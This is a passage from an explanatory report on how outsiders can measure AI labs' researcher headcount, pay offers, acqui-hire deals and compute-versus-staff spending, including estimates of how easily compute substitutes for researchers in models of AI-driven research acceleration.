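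The number of filings is a poor measure of hires. Employers file before the person starts, can cover several jobs with one form, and often file again when someone renews a visa or moves to another city. Filings can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the $100,000 fee that the US government introduced in September 2025 for many new H-1B applications.

Job advertisements are more current, and California and several other states require them to include a pay range. But the ranges are wide. The top of the range for Anthropic's London research engineering post, £435,000, is 74 per cent above the bottom, so the lab could raise everyone's salary by 8 per cent without changing the advertisement. Labs may also fill many posts from one advertisement, leave it online after they have stopped hiring, or recruit star researchers without advertising. Still, advertisements may be the best early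 sign of a hiring freeze, because a lab that stops hiring graduates can take down its graduate vacancies the same day, while its headcount falls only as people leave.

### Profiles, pay sites and leaks

Data companies such as PitchBook and Revelio Labs, and the investment firm SignalFire, estimate staff numbers partly or mainly from the career histories that people post online. Unlike companies' financial accounts, these histories show where people worked before and how experienced they are. But some researchers have no profile, and others take months to update theirs. People who leave a lab without a new job have little reason to update their profiles quickly, so the count may stay too high after hiring stops. Job titles don't always show what kind of work someone does, since scientists and engineers at Anthropic may list the same title.

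Employees report their own salary, bonus and shares on pay sites such as Levels.fyi. These reports cover total pay and appear quickly, but a site may have only a handful for a particular job at a particular lab. Contributors may not be typical employees, and they may value their shares differently.

Before labs published accounts, reporters were often the best source even for basic staff numbers. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Leaked information can be very recent, but leakers may want to impress investors, attract recruits or embarrass a rival. Reporters also hear more about extraordinary offers than ordinary ones, so news coverage exaggerates typical pay.

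### One offer, five figures

Suppose a lab offers a researcher a salary of $500,000 a year, $2 million in cash for joining, and shares worth $16 million. The shares vest, meaning that they become the researcher's property, in equal parts over four years. All of these descriptions of the offer are defensible:

| Description | Amount |
|---|---|
| Signing bonus, cash only | $2 million |
| Signing bonus, including all shares granted on joining | $18 million |
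| Pay in the first year | $6.5 million |
| Average pay per year | $5 million |
| Four-year total | $20 million |

Two identical offers would therefore seem to differ fourfold if one were reported as a four-year total and the other as yearly pay. Researchers also receive the full total only if they stay all four years. Someone who left after a year would receive at most $6.5 million, and less if the contract required them to repay part of the signing bonus. Kabir mentions a researcher who reportedly joined Meta for more than $1 billion and left after one year.

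The share price can also change. If it tripled soon after the researcher joined, the shares would be worth $48 million as they vested, and the four-year total would be $52 million. The company would still record $16 million for the shares, because US accounting rules generally value such an award on the grant date and spread that cost over the vesting period. A researcher's income can therefore be several times the amount the company records.

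This method also makes the accounts slow to reflect changes in pay offers. If a lab triples the value of the shares it offers, the average recorded cost per employee rises gradually as new awards replace old ones. It can keep rising for up to four years after offers stop rising, so an outsider could wrongly conclude that labs are still bidding up pay.

Pay at private companies is harder to measure because their shares have no market price. A recruiter may quote what investors paid in the latest funding round, while an accountant uses a lower valuation because employees usually hold shares with fewer rights. Some private companies also grant shares that vest only if the employee stays and the company is later sold or listed on a stock exchange. These companies record no cost for those shares until the sale or listing, then record several years' worth at once, so reported pay per employee can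 jump in that quarter even if nobody has received a better offer.

### Estimating Anthropic's researchers and their pay

Anthropic's filing, its London job advertisement and Epoch AI's estimate of typical pay at leading labs imply very different pay for an Anthropic researcher. The table converts pounds to dollars at an assumed rate of $1.30.

| Source | Who it covers | Pay or cost per year |
|---|---|---|
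| Filing, all personnel costs | All employees | $1.28 million |
| Filing, without shares | All employees | About $450,000 |
| Advertisement, base salary | One research engineering post in London | $325,000 to $566,000 |
| Epoch AI | Most researchers at leading labs | About $1 million |

None of the three sources gives the number of researchers, but an outsider could try to estimate it from cash costs. The midpoint of the advertised pay range is about $445,000, and adding a tenth for benefits and payroll taxes brings a researcher's cash cost to $490,000. If other employees cost $350,000 each, researchers would have to make up 71 per cent of staff, or about 3,800 people, for the average per employee to be $450,000.

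Small changes in the assumptions produce very different numbers. The right-hand column below uses the top of the advertised range, again with 10% added.

| Cash cost of each other employee | Researchers, if each costs $490,000 | Researchers, if each costs $620,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 |
| $425,000 | 2,000 | 700 |

The estimate of 3,800 researchers is sensitive even to rounding. If the $1.1 billion in share costs is rounded to the nearest $100 million, cash costs could be from about $415,000 to $490,000 per employee. At the upper end, the same calculation would count nearly all 5,300 employees as researchers.

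Using Epoch AI's estimate instead gives no plausible answer. If researchers cost $1 million each and the average employee costs $1.28 million, other employees must cost more than researchers on average. The most likely explanations are that a few very expensive people raise Anthropic's average and that the two sources value shares differently. An outsider can be confident that Anthropic has grown very quickly and pays very well, but could not use these sources to detect a 10 per cent change in researchers' pay or numbers.

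### What labs could measure

Labs could answer many of these questions from their own records. Chan and colleagues propose that labs track the number of researchers by team and seniority, excluding staff who build products on existing models or work in areas such as marketing and law. Labs would mostly need to compile records they already keep. Headcount alone would still be an ambiguous sign of automation.

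The proposal also covers differences in researchers' performance. A widening gap could mean that AI tools have become powerful enough to give a large advantage to researchers who use them well. Performance is hard to measure because a researcher may seem unproductive for a long time before a breakthrough. Chan and colleagues suggest substitute measures such as completed goals, code contributions, compute budgets and salaries. Salaries would be a poor choice because of the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay.

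Another measure is how a lab splits its compute between training, experiments, serving customers and running AI agents for its own staff. If the agents' compute use grows faster than customers' use, the lab is probably automating more of its work, whereas equal growth may mean the company is getting bigger. But if agents did twice as much research with half the compute per task, their total compute use would not change. Customer demand and pressure from investors could also change the split.

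Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking the compute share of research spending, which they call the capital share. They expect it to rise as AI takes over work from people, but larger training runs, more expensive chips or waste could also raise it. It could also fall while automation advances. A lab that spends $9 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers has a compute share of 90 per cent. If AI makes the researchers more valuable and rivals' offers double their pay, the share falls to 82 per cent. If the lab then freezes hiring and spends the savings on chips, the share rises again.

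Many of these measures would show automation only after it had happened. Labs might also understate it to avoid government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to check the figures. They suggest that outsiders start with headcount and compute use, which can be partly estimated from public sources.

### Voluntary disclosure

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), concludes that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies have little reason to spend money collecting the data, may not want rivals to see it, and may release only what helps them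 attract investment.

Anthropic had to include its accounts in its filing, because a company must publish them before it can sell shares to the public. But securities law exists to inform investors, who have less need to know how many of the staff do research or how much of their work AI has taken over.

The workshop considered hiring and spending useful but slow indicators. For example, a lab that dismissed junior engineers and hired more scientists might expect AI to take over the engineers' work soon. Toner and colleagues do not mark employment or spending patterns as especially valuable or easy to collect. They rate researchers' own impressions and measurements of the pace of AI research higher on both counts.

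One option they describe is for labs to give detailed, sensitive information to the government and a more general version to the public. Participants disagreed about how much of this should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government said labs were already willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could make labs more guarded, because their lawyers would have more say over what they released. The required measures could also become outdated. Governments could instead make informal requests, invite labs to testify or set up voluntary partnerships.

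Toner and colleagues also suggest stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI labs. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct. It would be legal for a lab to stop hiring because AI was doing the research, so an employee who revealed this might not be protected.

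## What labs have paid for researchers since 2025

Many of the best-known figures for researchers' pay come from Meta's attempt in 2025 to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That April, Meta released new versions of its Llama language models, which performed worse than it had hoped. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then began approaching researchers at rival labs himself, by email and WhatsApp, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima.

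### Meta's offers

In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) gives the price as $14.3 billion. Meta's accounts confirm the investment but not that exact figure. According to VectorShift's summary, they show $15.1 billion spent that quarter on stakes in private companies, including Scale. What Meta paid for Wang can't be worked out from these figures, because Meta also got nearly half of a working business.

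The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was making giant offers to many of his staff, "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest". Bosworth said Meta was not making such offers to everyone, and that the sum was not a signing bonus but "all these different things".

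Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, compared Altman's and Bosworth's statements with newspaper reports and concluded that Meta had offered a few people total packages worth $100 million. The New York Times reported that Meta had approached more than 45 OpenAI researchers and made formal offers to some of them, including at least one as high as $100 million. The Information described cash signing bonuses of at least $10 million plus at least $10 million in shares each year. A $20 million bonus with $20 million in shares a year for four years would come to $100 million, so Altman and Bosworth could have been describing the same offer.

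Wired then reported larger packages, of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. A Meta spokesman said this was false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led work on AI models at Apple, joined Meta for more than $200 million over several years. The largest reported offer to one person could have been worth $1.5 billion and went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Tulloch refused it but joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. He may have accepted different terms.

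| Payment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's stake in Scale AI | About $14.3 billion | Investment confirmed, exact price reported |
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million | Disputed: Altman's claim, Meta's denial |
| Whole packages for a few researchers | Up to $100 million | Reported by several newspapers |
| Largest packages at Meta's new lab | Up to $300 million over four years | Disputed: Wired's report, Meta's denial |
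| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million over several years | Reported |
| Andrew Tulloch's first offer | Up to $1.5 billion | Reported; he refused |
| OpenAI's retention bonuses | Up to $1.5 million each | Reported |
| Google's deal with Windsurf | About $2.4 billion | Reported; Google would not comment on the price |

Most researchers at Meta earned far less. Lutz puts pay for its research scientists at $305,000 to $581,000 a year, with a median of about $400,000. A package of $100 million over four years is $25 million a year, more than 60 times that median. The annual amount is close to what Meta paid top executives such as Bosworth, who received just under $24 million a year.

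### How rivals responded

By mid-August 2025 Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers and engineers, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google. Altman told staff that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people and "had to go quite far down their list", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). OpenAI still gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their shares sooner. Microsoft hired more than 20 people from Google, and xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Anthropic refused to match Meta's pay, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* by the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026).

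Retention bonuses are better evidence about ordinary researchers than offers to stars are, because a lab gives them to people it already knows well, and usually to more of them. But the rise in OpenAI's valuation probably benefited its staff more than any bonus did. In October 2025, more than 600 employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors, an average of roughly $11 million each, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. They had earned those shares over several years, so the sale is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would have paid a new recruit.

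### Licences instead of takeovers

A company can get another company's staff by buying the whole business, but in the United States it must notify the government of a large merger and wait before completing it. Since 2024, large technology companies have often avoided this requirement by hiring the people they want and paying the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up continues to exist, at least legally, under its old owners. This is still an acqui-hire, because the deal's main purpose is to obtain staff.

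Microsoft set the pattern in 2024 when it hired almost the whole team of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and paid $620 million for a licence, plus $30 million for a promise not to sue. Amazon paid about $330 million for a licence from Adept and hired its founders. Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehired its two founders.

The licence fee also gives the start-up's investors a reason to agree. If the founders left without such a deal, the investors would own a company without its most important people. *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (Walker, 2025) explains that the fee lets the company pay investors a dividend. Other employees may get little. At Inflection, early investors recovered 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, while ordinary employees' share options were worth almost nothing. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October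 2026, according to 宁明亮Seerning, and Disney offered only $20 million for some of its remaining technology licences. Two-year-old AI technology would have lost much of its value anyway, so the low offer is only weak evidence that Google's $2.7 billion had mostly bought people.

By 宁明亮Seerning's count, at least six deals of this kind had disclosed a total of more than $40 billion by November 2026. About 85 per cent of that came from Meta's stake in Scale and the $20 billion that Nvidia paid to license Groq's chip technology, so adding up acqui-hires greatly exaggerates spending on researchers. Licences may not remain a way around merger rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, announced a review of them in January 2026, and the Justice Department opened a case on the Groq deal. Neither agency had reached a conclusion by early November.

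### A price per person at Windsurf

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. The deal collapsed, partly because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. In July Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

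The number of people who moved to Google is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) describes them as the founders and "a small group of staffers". The price per person was $60 million if 40 people moved, $120 million if 20 did, and $30 million if 80 did.

Each of these figures is an upper bound on what Google paid for an average recruit, because the $2.4 billion also bought a licence. If the licence was worth $1 billion to Google, the average for 40 people falls from $60 million to $35 million. Part of the money also went to investors who never worked for Google. The average also doesn't show how much the price varied between recruits. If Google valued the two founders at half of the $2.4 billion, the other 38 people cost at most about $32 million each.

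The bound holds only if the $2.4 billion includes the recruits' future pay. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that it does. But *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal to advance AI coding* (Cai, Hu and Lamba) describes the whole sum as licence fees, in which case Google paid for salaries and shares on top of it.

The deal left out about 250 employees, Fortune (2025) reported. If 40 others moved, OpenAI's abandoned offer valued the company at about $10 million per employee. Google paid four fifths of what OpenAI had offered, without getting the product business or most of the staff. This suggests a few people accounted for much of Windsurf's value, at least to Google, which may also have wanted to keep them from its rivals.

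### Meta's hiring pause and later cuts

In August 2025 Meta stopped hiring for its AI division and barred employees from moving between teams within it. Only Wang could approve exceptions. A takeoff might also produce a surge in pay followed by a hiring freeze, but at Meta both happened within about four months of Zuckerberg's first approaches to researchers.

Meta attributed the pause to "basic organizational planning" after bringing in new people, and to its yearly budgeting. The company was dividing its AI staff into four teams at the time, which fits that explanation. Cost may also have mattered. That month, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley warned that the shares Meta and Google were giving to AI staff could leave less money for shareholders. In October, Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) reported that spending on talent and infrastructure was worrying investors. Neither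 planning nor cost, as an explanation for the pause, depends on AI doing researchers' work.

Meta soon resumed hiring. In its results for 2025, Meta said employee pay would be the second-largest reason for its cost growth in 2026, partly because it planned to hire more AI staff. People in AI, a company that analyses LinkedIn profiles, estimated that Meta recruited 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. The number of research scientists at Meta therefore stayed almost flat, although it was recruiting about two a day. Given the limits of online profiles, the net loss of seven could easily have been a small gain.

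Automation did play a part in Meta's plans for 2026. In January, Zuckerberg and his senior staff devised Project OT (Organization Transformation), which would have cut many teams by up to 60 per cent. AI agents would have done much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of able staff would have supervised the agents. They planned one round of layoffs in May and another in November, according to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*.

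Zuckerberg cancelled the November round of layoffs hours before the May round began. Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs in May, roughly 10 per cent of its staff, and moved another 7,000 people into AI roles. It said Project OT was meant to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priorities such as producing training data. Stan's account summarises a Reuters investigation by Katie Paul. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) found that employees had rebelled and the technology had disappointed, with agents writing far more code but not adding many more features. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind.

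The May cuts are therefore evidence that a company may dismiss people because it expects AI to do their work, even if the AI turns out not to be ready. They are weak evidence about AI researchers, because Project OT covered the whole company and Meta was still competing for researchers. In late June, Meta hired a group of AI safety specialists from the start-up Virtue AI. It dismissed them about three months later and blamed a clash of working styles, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

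### The American market in late 2026

Leading researchers still move often between American labs. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) does not give his pay. In September, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch was leaving after waiting for Meta to launch its new models. He would have had to give up any unvested shares.

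Advertised incentives for ordinary engineers are much smaller. Serval, an AI start-up trying to fill 100 engineering jobs in autumn 2026, offered signing bonuses of $30,000, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). These bonuses are a sign of strong demand, but one start-up's offers to engineers don't show whether typical pay at frontier labs rose or fell during 2026. Anthropic's average staff cost is a better guide to general pay levels, although it includes employees who do no research.

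### China: higher pay and fewer places

Chinese reports give more detail about ordinary researchers. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, published by the technology publication 智能涌现, draws on interviews with researchers and recruiters to describe rising pay at every level. The table converts its figures at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Pay | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Top model researchers | Over 100 million yuan a year ($14 million) | A few per company |
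| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million yuan a year ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Most sought-after graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more ($700,000) | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan a year ($280,000 to $420,000) | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | Up to 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day ($700 to $830) | Not given |

One researcher said the least an ordinary colleague would accept had risen in a year from just over 1 million yuan to just over 2 million. The apparent rise for interns is even larger but exaggerated, because it compares the best-paid interns of 2026 with doctoral interns of 2024, who earned an average of 10,000 yuan a month.

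Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruiting at ByteDance and Meituan, two large Chinese technology companies, gave a very different account in November 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵* (2026), many companies were building large models in 2023 and 2024, and new doctoral graduates without experience could earn 3 to 4 million yuan a year. By 2026 only a few of those companies were still competing, and some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at top labs could not get an interview. Wei thought there was a surplus even among the 100 best people working on base models, the general models on which companies build their products.

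Wei still considered 100 million yuan a year "not expensive" for the very best people, because companies spend tens of billions of yuan on training and a better team may decide whether the model succeeds. He expected that at most seven or eight model developers would remain in 2027, and that jobs purely for developing algorithms would disappear.

Both accounts can be true, because pay figures cover only people with offers, while Wei was also describing people without them. Suppose 100 graduates apply for research jobs in each of two years. Companies hire 60 of them at 2 million yuan each in the first year and 30 at 3 million in the second. Average pay for new recruits rises by half, but companies' total spending on them falls by 25 per cent, and the number of applicants rejected rises from 40 to 70.

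Other evidence from November supports this explanation. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than 100 moves among senior AI staff in a year, and a recruiter it interviewed said fewer teams were still building their own base models. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), an English account of the same report, says only about a dozen companies could still afford to spend heavily on training them. Recruiters said an offer below 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) would no longer tempt a senior researcher at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. Companies that had once hired mid-level candidates now wanted almost only people who had gone straight from a top university to a leading lab and completed whole projects there.

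The surplus among the top 100 is harder to reconcile with these pay levels. Researchers may not have lowered their demands yet, or companies may mainly want the few people who have led a large training run. The people quoted also have their own interests. Recruiters usually earn more when pay is higher. Wei now runs an AI start-up and advises surplus researchers to move into AI applications, so he may gain if they believe that jobs on base models are scarce.

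In China, pay for the most sought-after beginners has risen sharply, while good applicants are struggling to get interviews. Employers seem to be choosing fewer beginners and competing harder for them. If AI were taking over junior tasks, starting pay should instead stay flat or fall. Wei attributes the pattern to fewer companies building base models, which could produce it even if AI did no research.

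### What a deal price measures

The headline value of an offer can be much larger than the researcher's gain. Meta's packages included compensation for shares that researchers would lose by leaving their employers. A researcher who gave up $40 million in OpenAI shares for a $100 million package would have gained $60 million. Some recruits also hesitated because of Meta's poor record in AI, so Meta may have had to pay more than a leading lab would have for the same person. This could explain why a lab that was behind made the largest offers, although in Gan's model of the race, a hire is worth less to such a lab than to one that is level with its rivals.

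Part of what a company pays for a researcher may have nothing to do with the work the researcher will do. An employee of a large Chinese company told 智能涌现 that the company had listed a competitor's ten most important people and tried to hire each of them. If they refused, it encouraged them to start their own businesses and offered to help them find investors, since the competitor would lose them either way. Like the race premium, the amount a company spends to take people away from a competitor depends on how much it fears that competitor.

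Even very large offers to a few people cost a company like Meta little compared with its other spending. If each of its first 50 recruits had received $100 million over four years, which is probably far too high an estimate, they would have cost $1.25 billion a year. That is about 1 per cent of the $116 billion to $118 billion that Meta expected to spend on its operations in 2025. Meta could greatly overpay 50 people with little effect on its total spending, but paying several thousand researchers an extra $25 million a year each would cost more than its entire operations. Deal prices can therefore show what a few people were worth to particular bidders at a particular time, but they are very weak evidence of what an average researcher is worth.

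## Compute and staff in lab spending

A lab's budget covers all its researchers, including the many whose pay is never reported. It also shows how much the lab spends on chips for every dollar it spends on people. That ratio should rise as AI takes over research, but it can also rise for other reasons.

### Three companies' budgets

Epoch AI found enough data to break down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from news reports of the company's projections from late 2025.

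| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Not separated | 27% | 15% |

All three companies spent more on research and development compute than on their entire staff. MiniMax spent about $3 on this compute for each dollar of staff costs, and Z.ai spent about $2.50. Anthropic spent at least $1.40, and probably more, because its staff figure is all the spending that Epoch AI could not assign to compute.

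These ratios help explain why labs can afford high pay. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and uses $3 million of compute. A 30 per cent raise costs $300,000, which adds only 7.5 per cent to the combined cost of pay and compute. The lab recovers that money if the higher pay gets it a researcher who wastes $300,000 less compute, or 10 per cent of the compute budget.

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 covers every use, and both labs' UK accounts include only UK staff costs. DeepMind's compute is also uncertain, because Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025.

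### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent about $3.2 billion on staff over the same six months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

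| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | Nearly $10 billion |
| Staff, including shares | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Compute spending per dollar of staff costs | $2.84 | Just under $6 |

By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending almost $630,000 a month on compute for each employee, compared with the $106,920 in staff costs that Kabir calculated. The ratio of compute to staff spending had doubled within months, but quarterly revenue had also doubled. Compute rose only from 55 to about 59 per cent of revenue, while staff costs fell from 19 to 10 per cent. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was serving far more customers, not rapidly replacing people with chips. Serving more customers takes more chips but not many more people.

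Anthropic's staff costs fell from more than double its revenue in 2023 to 15 per cent of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to 杨. The company earns about $6.6 million a year per employee, compared with an estimated $3.2 million at Meta and $2.5 million at Google. A company whose AI did much of its work would have high revenue per employee, but so would any small company with a suddenly popular product.

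The ratio also depends on whether shares count as a staff cost. Without them, staff cost about $600 million in the third quarter, and compute cost 16 times as much. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, but without shares and non-cash gifts to charity it would have made $1.6 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of spending on staff or chips, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

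These sources do not give the most relevant figure, which is research compute divided by researchers' pay. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic's research and development expense was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. That is more than the company's total compute bill, so it must include other costs. If it covered only compute and staff, the compute share could range from 68 per cent, if every employee worked in research, to 92 per cent, if no compute went to customers. Other costs, such as buying training data, would widen the range.

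### What a change in shares implies

Spending shares can show how easily compute replaces researchers, but only if prices are also known. Suppose a lab wants to do a certain amount of research as cheaply as possible. It will move money from researchers to compute until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. If the elasticity of substitution is constant, this leads to

K / L = c × (w / r)^σ

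where K is research compute, L the number of researchers, w a researcher's pay, r the price of a unit of compute and σ the elasticity of substitution between the two. The constant c depends on how useful compute is compared with researchers. The lab spends rK on compute and wL on researchers, so multiplying both sides by r/w gives the ratio of its spending:

rK / wL = c × (w / r)^(σ − 1)

The table shows what happens if researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, either because their pay rises or because chips get cheaper.

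| Elasticity of substitution | Compute per researcher | Compute spending per dollar of researchers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Rises 380-fold | Rises 38-fold |
| 1 | Rises tenfold | Does not change |
| 0.5 | Rises about threefold | Falls to about a third |
| 0 | Does not change | Falls to a tenth |

A rising compute share therefore suggests an elasticity above 1, if compute has become cheaper relative to researchers and c has not changed.

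The jump in Anthropic's ratio is too large for this kind of substitution to explain easily. Even at an elasticity of 2.58, the cost of researchers relative to compute would have had to rise by more than 50 per cent between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter.

### One dataset, two elasticities

The figure of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who wanted to know whether AI could keep improving itself ever faster without more chips. In their model, the quality of AI algorithms, A, improves at the rate

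dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where F is the research effort that compute and researchers produce together, and θ sets the overall speed. A φ above 1 means that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, and a λ below 1 means that people working in parallel are less productive.

If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F has an upper limit, however many AI researchers the lab runs. Near that limit, another researcher, human or AI, adds almost nothing, as in the earlier example of the lab that ran out of chips. In this case, progress can explode only if φ is above 1, but then a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which they think is at least possible.

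The estimate of σ uses 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares compute per employee with pay relative to the price of compute, after allowing for permanent differences between labs. When researchers became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.58 per cent, so the estimated elasticity, σ, was about 2.58.

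Units of compute may be the wrong thing to count, though, because researchers often need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu also counted "frontier experiments", the number of such tests that a lab could run with its research compute. This measure gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, and that adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other.

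The estimates diverge because compute became much cheaper relative to pay while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, the largest training runs use 1,000 times as much of it, and pay doubles. A researcher then costs 20 times as much relative to compute. But a frontier experiment costs 100 times as much as before, so a researcher costs only a fiftieth as much relative to an experiment. If the lab's spending on compute per dollar of pay has risen tenfold, the share formula gives an elasticity of about 1.8 for compute and 0.4 for experiments. The first figure implies that the lab bought more compute because it had become cheaper, and the second that it spent more on experiments because they had become more expensive and it couldn't do without them.

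Whitfill and Wu do not say which estimate is right. The first has better data. But accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if only the amount of compute mattered.

They also repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | Compute and staff | Frontier experiments and staff |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
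| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1. At 0.89, a tenfold rise in the relative cost of researchers would reduce compute spending per dollar of pay by about 22 per cent, instead of raising it 38-fold. The estimate of 1.49 for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out an elasticity below 1.

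The last row covers the possibility that pay and compute rise together for another reason. If researchers learn to make better use of chips, labs will pay them more and give them more compute, even if neither can replace the other. Local wages for skilled workers affect what a lab must pay but should have little direct effect on how it does research, so they help separate the two explanations.

### How weak the data are

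Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had estimates of the compute each lab used for training runs, but not for experiments. They assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu assumed that OpenAI spent a third as much on other research compute as on final training runs. That ratio probably comes from two reported figures for 2024, $1 billion of "research compute amortization" and $3 billion of "compute to train models". Epoch AI finds it unclear what these figures cover, so the ratio may not compare those two kinds of spending. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That leaves about nine dollars of other research compute for each dollar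 spent on final runs, about 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed.

An error of this size would not affect the estimated elasticity if it were the same every year, because the elasticity depends on changes, not levels. But the true ratio may have changed a great deal. If it rose from a third to nine between 2014 and 2024, while researchers became 100 times as expensive relative to compute, the estimate of 2.58 would be about 0.7 too low. If the ratio fell instead, the estimate would be too high.

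The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments a lab can run never changes, and experiments per employee change only when headcount does. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects how headcount moved with prices and the size of training runs. It can't show whether labs ran fewer experiments when experiments became more expensive, which the elasticity is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

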